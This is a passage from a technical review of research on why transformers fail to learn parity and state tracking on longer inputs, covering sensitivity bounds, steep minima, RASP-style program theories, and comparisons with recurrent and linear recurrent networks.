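Liu and colleagues trained networks on 40-bit strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. They then tested them on unfamiliar data by keeping the length at 40 and varying the share of ones between 5 and 95 percent. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply as the share moved away from one half, while a recurrent network's accuracy stayed perfect throughout.

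This would be expected if the transformers were counting ones. A string that is 90 percent ones has about 36 of them, and only about one random training string in 11 million has that many. When Liu and colleagues sorted the test strings by number of ones, accuracy was lowest for counts that were rare in training.

The networks were less accurate at low counts than at high ones, even though 5 ones are exactly as rare as 35 in random 40-bit strings. This is probably because the networks also learned from the states partway through each string. In training, the count usually reaches 5 around the tenth bit, but in a test string with very few ones, it may still be 5 at the 40th. The networks had apparently associated low counts with early positions. Adding a random number to all the positions during training made that association useless, and accuracy at low counts improved greatly.

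In the second test, the networks trained on 40-bit strings and were tested on strings of 8 to 128 bits. Accuracy fell steeply past 40 bits, and in this test unfamiliar positions were a large part of the problem. Randomly shifting the positions by up to 400 places during training exposed the networks to every position in the test, which helped a lot. Removing the position information, which a network doesn't need for parity, also helped a lot. Neither change made the networks reliable on longer strings.

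Even once the positions are familiar, counts above 40 are still new, since no 40-bit string can contain them. But new counts probably don't fully explain why transformers fail on longer strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) tests a modified parity task in which a string passes only if its count is even *and* no higher than a set limit. A table for this task needs a row for each count up to the limit and one rule for all higher counts. If the limit is low, short strings can supply all of these. The transformers still failed to generalize to longer strings, though they did well on tasks that involved counting or majority votes.

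The averaging is one plausible cause. Four ones in 40 bits give an average of 0.1, and four ones in 80 bits give 0.05. To use its table on a longer string, the network must first convert the average back into a count, which it has been trained to do only at shorter lengths. The conversion must also be more precise, because adding a single one changes the average by 1/80 instead of 1/40. An off-by-one count always gives the wrong parity, whereas a small error changes the answer to a majority question only in close cases.

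### Pushing a transformer toward the step-by-step rule

Liu and colleagues also tried to train the network not to use the shortcut. They gave it a scratchpad, so that each bit in the input was followed by the resulting state. At test time the network filled in the states itself, one at a time, and it needed only the latest bit and the latest state to get the next one right.

The scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer strings. The network still had access to all the earlier bits, so it could keep counting them without using the written states. Liu and colleagues therefore added a recency bias, which weights attention toward nearby symbols. A network with access to only the latest bit and the latest state would have to apply the update rule, and the bias is a weaker form of that restriction. The bias would not be expected to help without the scratchpad, because the answer would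 then depend equally on nearby and distant bits.

With both changes, the transformer kept perfect accuracy when the share of ones shifted and when the strings grew to 128 bits. This is good evidence that the architecture can learn the intended algorithm, but weaker evidence about what transformers learn without such help, because the designers had to arrange the problem so that the shortcut was hard to use. The modified transformer also loses the speed that made the architecture attractive, since a 100-bit string now takes 100 sequential passes through the network.

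### Is an exact shortcut a failure?

Suppose a network learns a shortcut that gives the right answer for every string of every length it was trained on, but doesn't follow the intended algorithm. Has it failed?

Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a saving in sequential steps, and they insist that such a shortcut is a valid way to carry out the computation. In much of machine learning, the word instead refers to a misleading regularity, as when an image classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them. Their view is reasonable, because merging instructions in pairs is a standard and provably correct technique in parallel computing. Computer processors also routinely run independent instructions at the same time and still execute the program correctly. If the test designers expected the network to keep a running state and it found a faster method that always works, the designers overlooked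 a valid algorithm.

A network may not learn the shortcut exactly. A running state for parity has only two values, and both appear constantly in training. A count of the ones in a string has one more possible value than the string has bits, and the extreme values appear rarely or never. The accuracy of a network that tracks the count therefore depends on how well the training data covers a quantity that the task never required. Such a network can fail even on strings of the trained length, at counts too rare to affect its score. Liu and colleagues note that a shortcut in their sense, when only partly learned, can also be a shortcut in the bad sense.

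The claim that a network is "exact on all trained lengths" is usually a guess, and a score of 99.9 percent doesn't confirm it. The LaMDA models illustrate how relying on that guess can go wrong. Outside the trained counts, their answers had nothing to do with parity, and there was no sign that anything had changed.

When a shortcut is exact up to some length, its failure on longer inputs counts against the network only to the extent that the network could have done better. For shuffles of five objects, a transformer that answers in one pass must probably fail at some length because it has too few layers, so it would be unfair to blame it for not having learned the rule. For parity, Kozachinskiy and Steifer have shown that four layers are enough and that the same network can work at every length. The LaMDA models had more than enough layers, but what they learned from short strings still failed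 on longer ones.

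## Why transformers find parity hard to learn

A transformer can fail at parity for three reasons. There may be no setting of its weights that computes parity. Such a setting may exist, but training may not find it. Or training may find weights that work only on inputs of the lengths seen in training. Adding layers can help in the first case, but it does little for a network that already has enough layers and trains badly.

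In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that it computed parity perfectly. They then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads on the task, and tried many other settings, but never got one to learn it.

### Weights that compute parity

In the first result on transformers and parity, Hahn (2019, *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*) showed that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and "hard" attention computes parity at every input length. Hard attention is an idealization in which each attention head copies information only from the position with the highest score.

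To prove this, Hahn fixed a small share of the bits to values that attract the highest attention scores, so that the first layer's heads attend to almost none of the other bits. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends on only a few of the remaining bits, however long the string is. A long enough string therefore has unfixed bits that don't affect the output, even though flipping any one of them changes the parity.

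Real transformers use soft attention, which averages over the input. Hahn's result for these models is weaker. With fixed weights, changing one bit of an $n$-bit string moves the final activation by at most a constant divided by $n$. In a recurrent network that tracks parity, by contrast, one flipped bit flips the hidden state completely, however long the string. A transformer could still classify every string correctly under this limit, but only by a very small margin on long strings.

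Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer that computes parity by turning the number of ones into a position and checking whether that position is odd or even. For 10110, the first layer averages the bits and gets 3/5. Each position has a code equal to its place divided by the length, so the third position's code is also 3/5. The small network after attention compares the average with each code and marks the position where they match. The second layer has one head that favors odd positions and another that favors even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows that the marked position is odd, so the number of ones is too. The real construction also counts a marker at the start of the string. The position codes replace a table of counts, so the network doesn't have to get wider for longer strings.

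This transformer made no errors on random strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its confidence was as low as Hahn's result predicts. By Chiang and Cholak's formula, it assigns a probability of at most 0.50005 to the right answer for a 99-bit string. They could restore the confidence with layer normalization, which rescales the activity at each position to a standard size, but only by leaving out a small constant that practical implementations include for numerical stability.

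The position code is the unrealistic part because it depends on the length of the input. Position 3 has the code 0.3 in a string of ten and 0.03 in a string of 100, whereas transformers normally use the same code for a position whatever the input's length. In most language models, a position also has no access to what comes after it, so the total length is not available there.

Kozachinskiy and Steifer removed this dependence on length in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025), but they needed a third layer. Their solution required every position to receive information from every other, which excludes left-to-right language models, and they set no limit on the size of the position codes. Another 2025 construction, by Yang and colleagues, works from left to right with two layers and no position codes beyond a start marker. But it returns to hard attention and again omits the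 constant from layer normalization, and standard gradient training can't work with either choice.

The four-layer transformer that Kozachinskiy and Steifer published with Przemysław Wałęga in 2026 needs none of these assumptions. It also turns a count into a position. The hard part is making ordinary soft attention concentrate on exactly the right position. One layer computes a number that encodes the count, the next magnifies it, and a third scores the matching position above every other by a margin that grows like $n^6$. This works only if ones make up a small share of the string, so the extra layer splits the bits into a fixed number of interleaved groups, and the final small network combines the groups' parities.

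The setup is only relatively realistic, because its position codes include the tenth power of the position, which is $10^{20}$ for the hundredth bit. Still, the result shows that the architecture itself does not prevent a transformer from computing parity.

### Average sensitivity and the one-layer limit

The same 2026 paper proves that one layer is too few. The proof uses average sensitivity, which measures how strongly a yes-or-no function depends on its individual input bits. A string's sensitivity is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of the same length.

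Three bits are enough to see the difference between parity and majority (whether most of the bits are ones).

| Strings | Flips that change the parity | Flips that change the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 000 and 111 | 3 | 0 |
| The other six | 3 | 2 |
| Average over all eight | 3 | 1.5 |

In 001, for example, most bits are 0. Flipping either 0 makes most bits 1, while flipping the 1 leaves the majority at 0. In 000, no single flip changes the majority.

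The average sensitivity of parity is always $n$, the highest possible value. For majority it grows only like the square root of $n$, because most long strings are not close to a tie. At 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

Kozachinskiy and Steifer prove that a function $f_n$ computed by a one-layer transformer satisfies

$$\text{as}(f_n) = O\left(\sqrt{n}\,(\log n)^{O(1)}\right),$$

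where as($f_n$) is the average sensitivity on strings of length $n$. In words, it can grow about as fast as the square root of the length, give or take some logarithms. Parity grows faster, so from some length on, a one-layer transformer of fixed width must get strings wrong.

The proof starts from the fact that in a one-layer transformer only the attention at the last position affects the answer. Each head there divides one weighted sum over the positions by another. Once the last bit is fixed, every other bit affects only its own term in each sum, so both sums are polynomials of degree one in the other bits. The rest of the computation is a fixed amount of arithmetic and comparison, so the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem implies that the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. Daniel Kane proved in 2014 that the sign of such a polynomial has an average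 sensitivity of at most roughly $\sqrt{n}$. Since the answer can change only when one of this fixed number of signs changes, its average sensitivity can't be much above $\sqrt{n}$ either.

Minsky and Papert's proof about perceptrons also expressed a machine's decision as the sign of a polynomial. Newer methods for proving limits on one-layer transformers had failed on parity. One of them divides the input bits between two parties and measures how much one must tell the other. Parity requires only one bit of communication, so this method can't show that it is hard.

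The bound is close to the best possible, since a one-layer transformer can compute majority. The argument doesn't extend to deeper networks, because a two-layer transformer can compute parity under Chiang and Cholak's assumptions.

### Steep minima

Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, ideally until the loss reaches a minimum. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and steep otherwise.

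Chiang and Cholak varied only one weight in their own solution, the one that scales the average number of ones. The loss rose and fell so quickly that training would have trouble returning to the solution after even a slight change in that weight. This happens because small changes in the weight can flip the answer. If the string has 50 ones, raising the weight by 2 percent moves the mark from position 50 to position 51 and flips the answer, while raising it by 4 percent moves the mark to position 52 and restores the original answer.

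This could have been a quirk of one hand-built network. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that it isn't. They measure steepness by nudging all the weights (position codes excepted) in a random direction by a small distance $\rho$ and taking the average squared change in the output. Call this $S_{\rho,n}$ for strings of length $n$. For a transformer $T$ that always outputs exactly 1 or −1, they show that

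$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\, \liminf_{n \to \infty} S_{\rho,n}(T) \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{as}_n(T)}{n} - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. The order of the limits matters. One first picks a nudge, as small as one likes, and then lets the strings grow.

For parity, the fraction on the right is 1. The squared change would be 1 if the nudged network answered 0, halfway between its two options, on every string. So any nudge, however small, ruins the network's answers on long enough strings. For majority, the fraction goes to zero, so the theorem predicts no such problem.

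Parity is hard to learn because of the averaging. Flipping one bit of $n$ changes an average by about $1/n$ but reverses the parity, so the network has to amplify this small difference. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalization, which divides the activity at a position by its spread and so amplifies strongly when the spread is tiny. Hahn and Rofin prove that for parity, some combination of the two has to increase with input length. This kind of amplification is fragile because a small change in the weights can alter the spread and remove most of the effect.

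They tested the prediction by training transformers on parity, majority and two easier functions (the first bit, and the mean of all the bits). They used lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each combination. For parity, steepness rose steadily with length. For the other three functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, steepness rose sharply exactly when the loss fell to zero.

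Hahn and Rofin also tested how transformers generalize to strings they haven't seen. They generated random yes-or-no functions of ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and used the trained models to fill in the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, especially when there was little training data. New transformers that learned the completed functions in full also reached flatter minima than those that learned the originals. Transformers thus tend to fill gaps in their data with functions that are less sensitive to changes in single bits, and parity is the worst target for this tendency because flipping any bit changes its output.

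The theorem applies in the limit of very long strings, and it describes where solutions lie, not whether training reaches them. The experiments leave out the runs that did not converge. Transformers do sometimes learn parity at moderate lengths. The best two-layer networks of Liu and colleagues learned it on 100-bit strings, while others fell well short. Steep minima fit these mixed results well, since they would make training unreliable without making success impossible.

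Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, approach the matter from the other side and ask which functions have flat solutions. They use the fact that any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, each taken over some subset of the bits. If bits are written as 1 and −1, the parity of a subset is the product of its members, and the majority of three bits is

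$$\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2x_3.$$

To get the average sensitivity from such a sum, we square each coefficient, multiply it by the number of bits in its term, and add the results. Here that gives ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¾ = 1.5, as in the table. The parity of $n$ bits is a single term containing all of them.

Lintilhac and Shaikh construct a transformer for functions of this kind and show that its steepness is at most proportional to the number of terms times the cube of the largest term's size. They use this to derive an upper limit on a trained network's error on new strings of the same length, provided that training finds a solution whose weights and steepness are no greater than theirs. In their tests, learned networks met this condition by a factor of roughly 100. For parity, the limit on the error grows exponentially with length if the network answers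 at once, but only linearly if it writes out the running parity.

These are upper limits, so the exponential one does not prove that the error is large, but the experiments suggest that it is. With 8,192 training examples, the gap between training error and test error grew faster than linearly as the terms got bigger. Training converged only for terms of up to five bits, and at five bits it took many times longer than for smaller terms.

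### Sparse parity is mostly a search problem

Sparse parity is easy to mistake for the task in this report. In sparse parity, the answer depends on only a few of the bits, say the 4th, 17th and 31st of 50, and the learner has to work out from examples which bits those are.

A learner that has to find which three bits out of 50 determine the answer has 19,600 combinations to choose from. Finding two of the three gives no hint that they are right, because in random strings the answer is still equally likely to be odd or even whatever those two bits are. Once the learner has found all three, it can get their parity from a table with four rows, one for each possible number of ones, and the table stays the same if the string grows to 5,000 bits.

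Ordinary parity depends on every bit, so a model doesn't have to find the relevant ones. The difficulty is in combining them all, and it grows with the string's length. Average sensitivity reflects this difficulty, at 3 for the sparse task above and 50 for ordinary parity on the same strings. Hahn and Rofin cite earlier findings that transformers learn sparse parities well, which fits their theory. Lintilhac and Shaikh's results suggest that transformers do so only while the number of relevant bits is small.

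Success on sparse parity is therefore evidence that a network can pick out the relevant inputs, but almost no evidence that it can track state. A network that fails may simply not have found those inputs. Sparse parity also differs from parity with a cap on the number of ones, where any position may matter.

### Short programs and longer strings

Even if training on short strings brings a transformer close to a solution that works at every length, Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that any remaining error in the weights will typically make its answers unreliable on sufficiently long strings.

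Transformers can also fail at new lengths for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. Chiang and Cholak trained some to report the first bit of a string, a function with an average sensitivity of 1. After training at length 10, the networks did barely better than guessing at length 1,000, because the attention that should go to the first position had spread across 100 times as many positions. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the length fixed this completely. Hahn and Rofin's analysis indicates that the same change, at least in the input layer, would not make parity easier.

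*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to predict which tasks transformers will learn in a way that generalizes to longer inputs. It builds on RASP, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to roughly one transformer layer. A RASP program can transform each position separately or gather information across positions as attention does, but it has no loops. The paper's version, RASP-L, also removes operations that transformers represent or learn badly. Its numbers are small integers, and a program can compare positions or step to a neighboring one but cannot do other arithmetic on positions.

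They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect performance is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at all lengths, a short RASP-L program expresses the solution, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits it but fails on other inputs.

Results on several tasks supported this. Transformers that had learned to find the most frequent symbol in a sequence could still do so in much longer sequences. Those trained to copy sequences of up to 40 different symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly, because a short program can look up the current symbol and output the one that followed it. When the sequences contained only two symbols, each repeated many times, this lookup no longer worked and the transformers failed to generalize to longer sequences.

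Parity without written steps meets the first condition, as the four-layer construction shows, but fails the second. A program without loops can't update a running state bit by bit, so it must add up all the ones and then check whether the sum is odd. The sum soon exceeds the small integers that RASP-L allows, and nothing in training pushes a network to learn sums larger than those in its training data. The known constructions avoid this problem by calculating with positions, which RASP-L forbids. In the experiments, none of the 20 runs at any training length up to 45 generalized to longer strings.

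Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the conjecture wasn't fully formal. Without a complete definition of RASP-L, nobody could prove that parity has no short RASP-L program.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave a precise version in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They used C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. Position information is limited to nearby positions and repeating patterns. They then defined an idealized learner that, for each $n$, picks one of the simplest transformers that are correct on all strings of up to $n/2$ symbols, with simplicity measured by depth, weight size and a few similar quantities. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every large enough $n$ the chosen transformer is correct up to length $n$.

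Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program computes parity. A program that checked whether the count of ones is 0, 2, 4 and so on would need an endless list. By contrast, C-RASP can easily express whether a string has an even number of symbols, because it can use a repeating pattern of positions that alternates between odd and even.

They trained transformers on 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks, using inputs of up to 50 symbols, and ran a final test on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the tasks and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized to the longer inputs on the 13 tasks with programs but failed on the other four.

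One of the failures bears directly on variable assignment. The task was to decide which of two symbols came last, disregarding any number of "ignore" symbols after it. This amounts to tracking one variable that later lines overwrite, as in the flip-flop strings of Liu and colleagues. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) attributes the persistent errors on those strings to the same lack of a C-RASP program. High sensitivity accounts for much of the trouble with parity, but it doesn't explain this failure, because the answer for a random string depends on only the last few symbols. Transformers can therefore fail to generalize to longer inputs even when a task has low sensitivity.

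According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), C-RASP has since become the standard tool for such predictions. An extension covers tasks in which the set of symbols grows with the length of the input. The guarantees still apply to idealized learners, which know the right answer for every short string and find the best solution. The original theorem also does not rule out that a transformer might generalize on a task that has no C-RASP program.

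Parity with a cap on the number of ones is the best apparent counterexample to the claim that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a C-RASP program exists for the task. The cap makes the list of even counts finite, so such a program exists and transformers should generalize, but they fail even with a cap as low as 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* offers a possible explanation based on program size. The list grows in proportion to the cap, and no drastically shorter program exists, so the number of training examples that guarantees success may grow exponentially with the cap. The guarantee needs far fewer examples when the task is only to check whether the number of ones exceeds the cap, because that program only has to contain the cap in binary, which takes a few digits.

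This saves the hypothesis, but with drawbacks. The exponential figure is again an upper limit, so it is compatible with the failures but doesn't prove that transformers need that much data. The problem is worse for C-RASP as a whole, because no general method can calculate how long the training strings must be. The hypothesis also now requires a small program rather than just any program, which is closer to what Zhou and colleagues originally conjectured.

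Parity becomes easy to program once loops are allowed. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives a solution that repeats a short RASP-L program more times for harder problems. Transformers trained to reuse their layers in this way generalized to longer inputs better than the baseline methods.

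## Recurrent networks as a comparison

A recurrent network is a natural control for the experiments on transformers because it has to pass everything through a single memory. If both train on the same short strings and only the transformer fails on longer ones, the examples were good enough to learn from, and something about the transformer must have caused the failure.

Ebrahimi and colleagues call the recurrent network's tendency to update step by step an "induction bias", after mathematical proofs that establish a single step and then repeat it. The tendency arises because delaying updates takes more memory. A recurrent network that waited ten bits before updating the parity would have to store those bits, which can take 1,024 different forms, while the parity has only two possible values. A transformer avoids this extra storage because it can reread the input.

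Recurrent networks can still memorize, at least for a while. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a small recurrent network on every string of up to ten bits and recorded which values its memory took. Early in training, the memory took a different value for each string, so the network was in effect storing a list of cases. Around the time the training error reached zero, these values began to merge. If two strings should give the same answer and the network already gets one right, moving the other's memory value toward that string's value quickly reduces the error. In all 103,460 pairs that merged, the two strings call for the same answer whatever bits follow.

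Once two strings share a memory value, the network treats them identically. After enough of these mergers, every update led to an existing value, which fixed the network's behavior at all lengths. The network computed parity correctly on strings of up to 10,000 bits. It had more than two states, but the extra ones were duplicates, and removing them left exactly the two-state rule for parity.

This outcome depended on the training conditions, so a single memory favors the intended algorithm but does not guarantee it. With too few examples or too large starting weights, the networks still fitted their training strings perfectly but did no better than chance on strings of 100 bits.

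### How much data each design needs

Ebrahimi and colleagues used more than 200,000 training runs to compare how many examples the two designs need. The main task was addition modulo m, in which a network adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after division by m. With m = 2, this is parity. They varied m from 2 to 100 and the maximum list length from 5 to 30, and repeated part of the study with rearrangements of five items, where order matters. For each combination, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded. The search went up to 16 million examples where that many existed.

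The comparison included a six-layer transformer and two recurrent networks. One was an LSTM, a 1997 design that uses gates to control what its memory keeps. The other was a "dense" linear network, in which each input selects a matrix that multiplies the memory. The transformer and the LSTM each had about 4.7 million weights, not counting the parts that encode and decode symbols.

There were three kinds of supervision. For example, the list 3, 4, 1, 2 with m = 5 has running totals 3, 2, 3 and 0. With answer-only training, the network gets feedback only on the final 0. With a scratchpad, it reads the whole list and then writes 3, 2, 3, 0, and it can use each total to work out the next. With labels at each input, it must output 3 on reading the 3, then 2 on reading the 4, and so on, without reading its own outputs.

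The table gives the smallest sufficient training set for lists of 2 to 20 numbers, with all lengths equally common.

| Network and task | Answer only | Scratchpad | Label at each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, parity | not learned | 744 | 2,000 |
| LSTM, parity | 64 | 13,400 | 2 |
| Dense linear network, parity | 38 | not learned | 2 |
| Transformer, modulo 5 | not learned | 1,700 | 2 million |
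| LSTM, modulo 5 | not learned | 68,100 | 80 |

For addition modulo 5, the transformer needed 1,700 examples with a scratchpad and 2 million with labels at each input, although both formats supply the same running totals. Each output takes less work with a scratchpad, because the transformer only adds one number to the total it has just written. With labels, it has to produce the 20th total in one pass through six layers, so it must learn to combine 20 numbers at once.

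When a recurrent network is trained with a label at each input, each label gives the parity its memory should hold at that step, so it tests a single update. Parity has only four kinds of update (two states times two bits), and a couple of strings can include each kind many times, so two examples could be enough. However, that figure comes from the best of 15 runs, and luck plays a part with sets this small.

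Training on answers alone shows most clearly what each design learns without guidance. For parity on strings of up to ten bits, the transformer needed 549 examples, more than a quarter of all strings of those lengths, and the LSTM needed 21. For strings of up to 30 bits, the LSTM needed 54 examples of mixed lengths, but only 16, none longer than four bits, when Ebrahimi and colleagues supplied the shortest strings first. However, the LSTM did not reach near-zero error on addition modulo 5 at length 20, and larger moduli were harder still.

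### Separate solutions for separate lengths

All of these tests used lengths seen in training, so unfamiliar positions can't explain the transformer's need for data. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that the transformer needs the data because it learns each length more or less from scratch.

On addition modulo 5, with each design in the format that suits it, the transformer with a scratchpad needs 30 examples for lists of exactly ten numbers and 1,100 for lists of 2 to 10 numbers. The LSTM with labels at each input needs 70 and 107, respectively. Covering the eight other lengths therefore takes a few dozen more examples for the LSTM and more than a thousand more for the transformer.

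They summarize this comparison as a sharing factor,

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}},$$

where $N_n$ is the number of examples needed to learn length $n$ alone and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number needed to learn all lengths up to $L$ together. If examples of one length help with the others, the factor is above 1. If a network learns every length in isolation, it is about 1.

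For the transformer with a scratchpad, the factor was 0.28. Nine separate transformers, one for each length, would together have needed 28 percent of the data that a single transformer needed for all nine, so learning some lengths interfered with learning others. With answer-only training and with labels, the transformer's factor was around 1 or lower, while both recurrent networks had factors well above 1. The results followed the same pattern for rearrangements of five items and for transformers modeled on two newer designs, Llama 3 and Pythia.

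A low sharing factor is indirect evidence, since it measures data, not the network's internals. The scratchpad may itself cause some of the interference, because a transformer must look up the next number in the list to write the next total, and how far back that number lies depends on the list's length. Still, a test on lists twice as long as any in training supports the same conclusion. The transformer did hardly better than guessing in every format, while the LSTM with labels was perfect for every m up to 20. In general, the networks that shared across lengths were the ones that kept working on longer lists.

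### What a single memory costs

The transformer does better in the scratchpad column of the table. On addition modulo 5, the LSTM with a scratchpad needed 40 times as many examples as the transformer, and about 850 times as many as it needed when trained with labels at each input instead.

The likely reason is that a recurrent network finishes reading before it starts to write its totals, so its memory has to contain the entire list. There are about 95 trillion possible lists of 20 numbers from 0 to 4, compared with five possible running totals. The transformer can look back at the list as it writes. The LSTM with a scratchpad also did little better than guessing at twice the trained length, so its recurrent design did not help when the format required recall instead of a running state.

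*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) adds recurrence to a transformer by also giving its later layers their own final state from the previous symbol. When tracking swaps among five items in sequences eight times as long as those in training, this network gave the right final order 97 percent of the time, while an ordinary transformer did so less than 1 percent of the time. When the network passed the state on only once every four symbols, its accuracy on 64-bit parity stayed at 99 percent, but its accuracy on swaps at the same length fell from 100 percent to 20 percent. This comparison is close to a direct test of the memory, because it changes how often the network updates that memory.

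*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that recurrence helped only when the input represented operations and positions suitably, and that accuracy still fell toward chance on much longer sequences.

The other cost is speed, since each update has to wait for the last. Linear recurrent networks are an attempt to avoid the wait. They restrict the update to

$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t),$$

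where the multiplier $a$ and the added term $b$ may depend on the input but not on the memory. Multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6, so a computer can merge neighboring updates in pairs and finish in a few rounds, just as one can merge "flip" and "keep" instructions. Mamba and DeltaNet, two well-known alternatives to the transformer, work this way.

The restriction also has a drawback. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that arbitrary state updates require recurrence, but that the most popular form of recurrence cannot track state.

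### Flipping a sign

Linear updates can compute parity with a memory of one number:

$$h_t = (1 - 2x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad h_0 = 1.$$

The multiplier is 1 when the bit $x_t$ is 0, which leaves the memory unchanged, and −1 when the bit is 1, which flips the memory's sign. On 10110, the memory takes the values −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, and the final −1 means the number of ones is odd. In general, $h_t$ is −1 raised to the number of ones so far.

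Mamba and DeltaNet originally allowed only multipliers between 0 and 1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that this rules parity out. Feed such a network a string of ones, so that every step uses the same $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is less than 1, the memory approaches the fixed value $h^* = b/(1-a)$, and after $k$ steps

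$$h_k - h^* = a^k\,(h_0 - h^*).$$

Since $a^k$ is never negative, the memory stays on one side of $h^*$ and moves closer to it at each step. With $a = 0.5$, the gap after 50 steps is less than a quadrillionth of its initial size. Odd and even strings soon have memory values too close to distinguish at limited precision. If $a$ is exactly 1, the memory grows by $b$ at each step, so the network counts but must still determine whether the count is odd. Eventually the count also becomes too large for the available precision.

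The proof also covers memories of many numbers and any fixed number of layers. In that case, the eigenvalues of the update matrix replace the multiplier. These are the factors by which the matrix scales the memory along particular directions. Parity requires at least one negative or complex eigenvalue.

The remedy is to replace a multiplier $s$ between 0 and 1 with $2s - 1$, which lies between −1 and 1 and takes no extra computation. Grazzi and colleagues trained models with each multiplier on strings of 3 to 40 bits and tested them on strings of 40 to 256 bits. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the change raised Mamba's best score in three runs from 0 to 1 and DeltaNet's from 0.017 to 1. A transformer scored 0.022.

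Negative multipliers matter for variable assignment as well. DeltaNet's update matrix is $I - \beta kk^\top$, where $k$ is a direction of length 1 and $\beta$ sets the strength of the update. For two variables, with $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, this is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1-\beta/2 & \beta/2 \\ \beta/2 & 1-\beta/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $\beta = 2$, the matrix swaps the two values. At $\beta = 1$, the upper limit of the original range, the matrix replaces both values with their average and loses the information about which was which. In tests on swaps among five items, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, while a five-layer DeltaNet with the original range worked only slightly beyond the length it was trained on.

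One such update can at most swap two items. Rearranging five items can take four swaps, and accuracy dropped when the inputs included larger rearrangements. A single multiplier also can't count modulo 3, because repeated multiplication by a real number can alternate between two values but can't cycle through three. Two reflections in a row make a rotation, which can cycle through three values.

### When rounding does the work

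The proof against nonnegative multipliers assumes that the network multiplies exactly. Real computers round the results, and in November 2026 *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proved that rounding can change what such networks can do. This helps explain why, surprisingly, networks with nonnegative eigenvalues succeeded at some periodic tasks in the paper's experiments.

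The example is small enough to check by hand. Take a DeltaNet update with the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 0 and 1. Start with the memory (0.12, 0.15). In exact arithmetic, one update gives (0.1152, 0.1536), and every later update leaves it there. Now round each product to two decimal places before adding. The first entry becomes 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11 and the second 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. A second update gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 and 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, which is the starting point. The memory alternates between two values forever, so the network can tell whether it has read an even or odd number of ones.

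This proves that a solution exists, given a particular rounding rule and well-chosen numbers, but not that training finds such solutions or that the successful networks used one. The same paper also gives a construction that needs no rounding. A network that applies two matrices per input can combine two with nonnegative eigenvalues into a rotation by a sixth of a turn, and parity can be read from the resulting cycle of six states. This agrees with the earlier theorem because the combined update has complex eigenvalues.

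### Errors that do not fade

A recurrent network that can represent the right update can still fail if small errors build up. Suppose the sign-flipping memory is at 0.9 when it should be at 1. The next 1 in the input takes it to −0.9, and the one after that takes it back to 0.9. The error never shrinks, and new errors add to it.

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that this holds for linear updates in general. Some input sequences, such as two ones in parity, return every state to itself. A linear update that leaves all the correct memory values unchanged over such a sequence also leaves any error between them unchanged. A nonlinear update can pull nearby values back toward the correct ones.

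Researchers trained networks on sequences of up to 60 inputs, then measured the longest test sequences, up to 1,000 inputs, on which accuracy stayed at or above 90 percent. On parity, a simple nonlinear network and a version of Mamba with negative multipliers both reached 1,000. On rearrangements of three items, the nonlinear network again reached 1,000, but the Mamba version reached only 100 with one layer and 200 with two. Most other linear networks also failed early on this task, although one with two layers reached 1,000.

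Parity is a weak test of whether a network corrects its errors, because it has only two states and a memory that has drifted from 1 to 0.4 still has the right sign. A linear network can therefore pass at many times the trained length and still fail on longer sequences.

### Tracking variables in code

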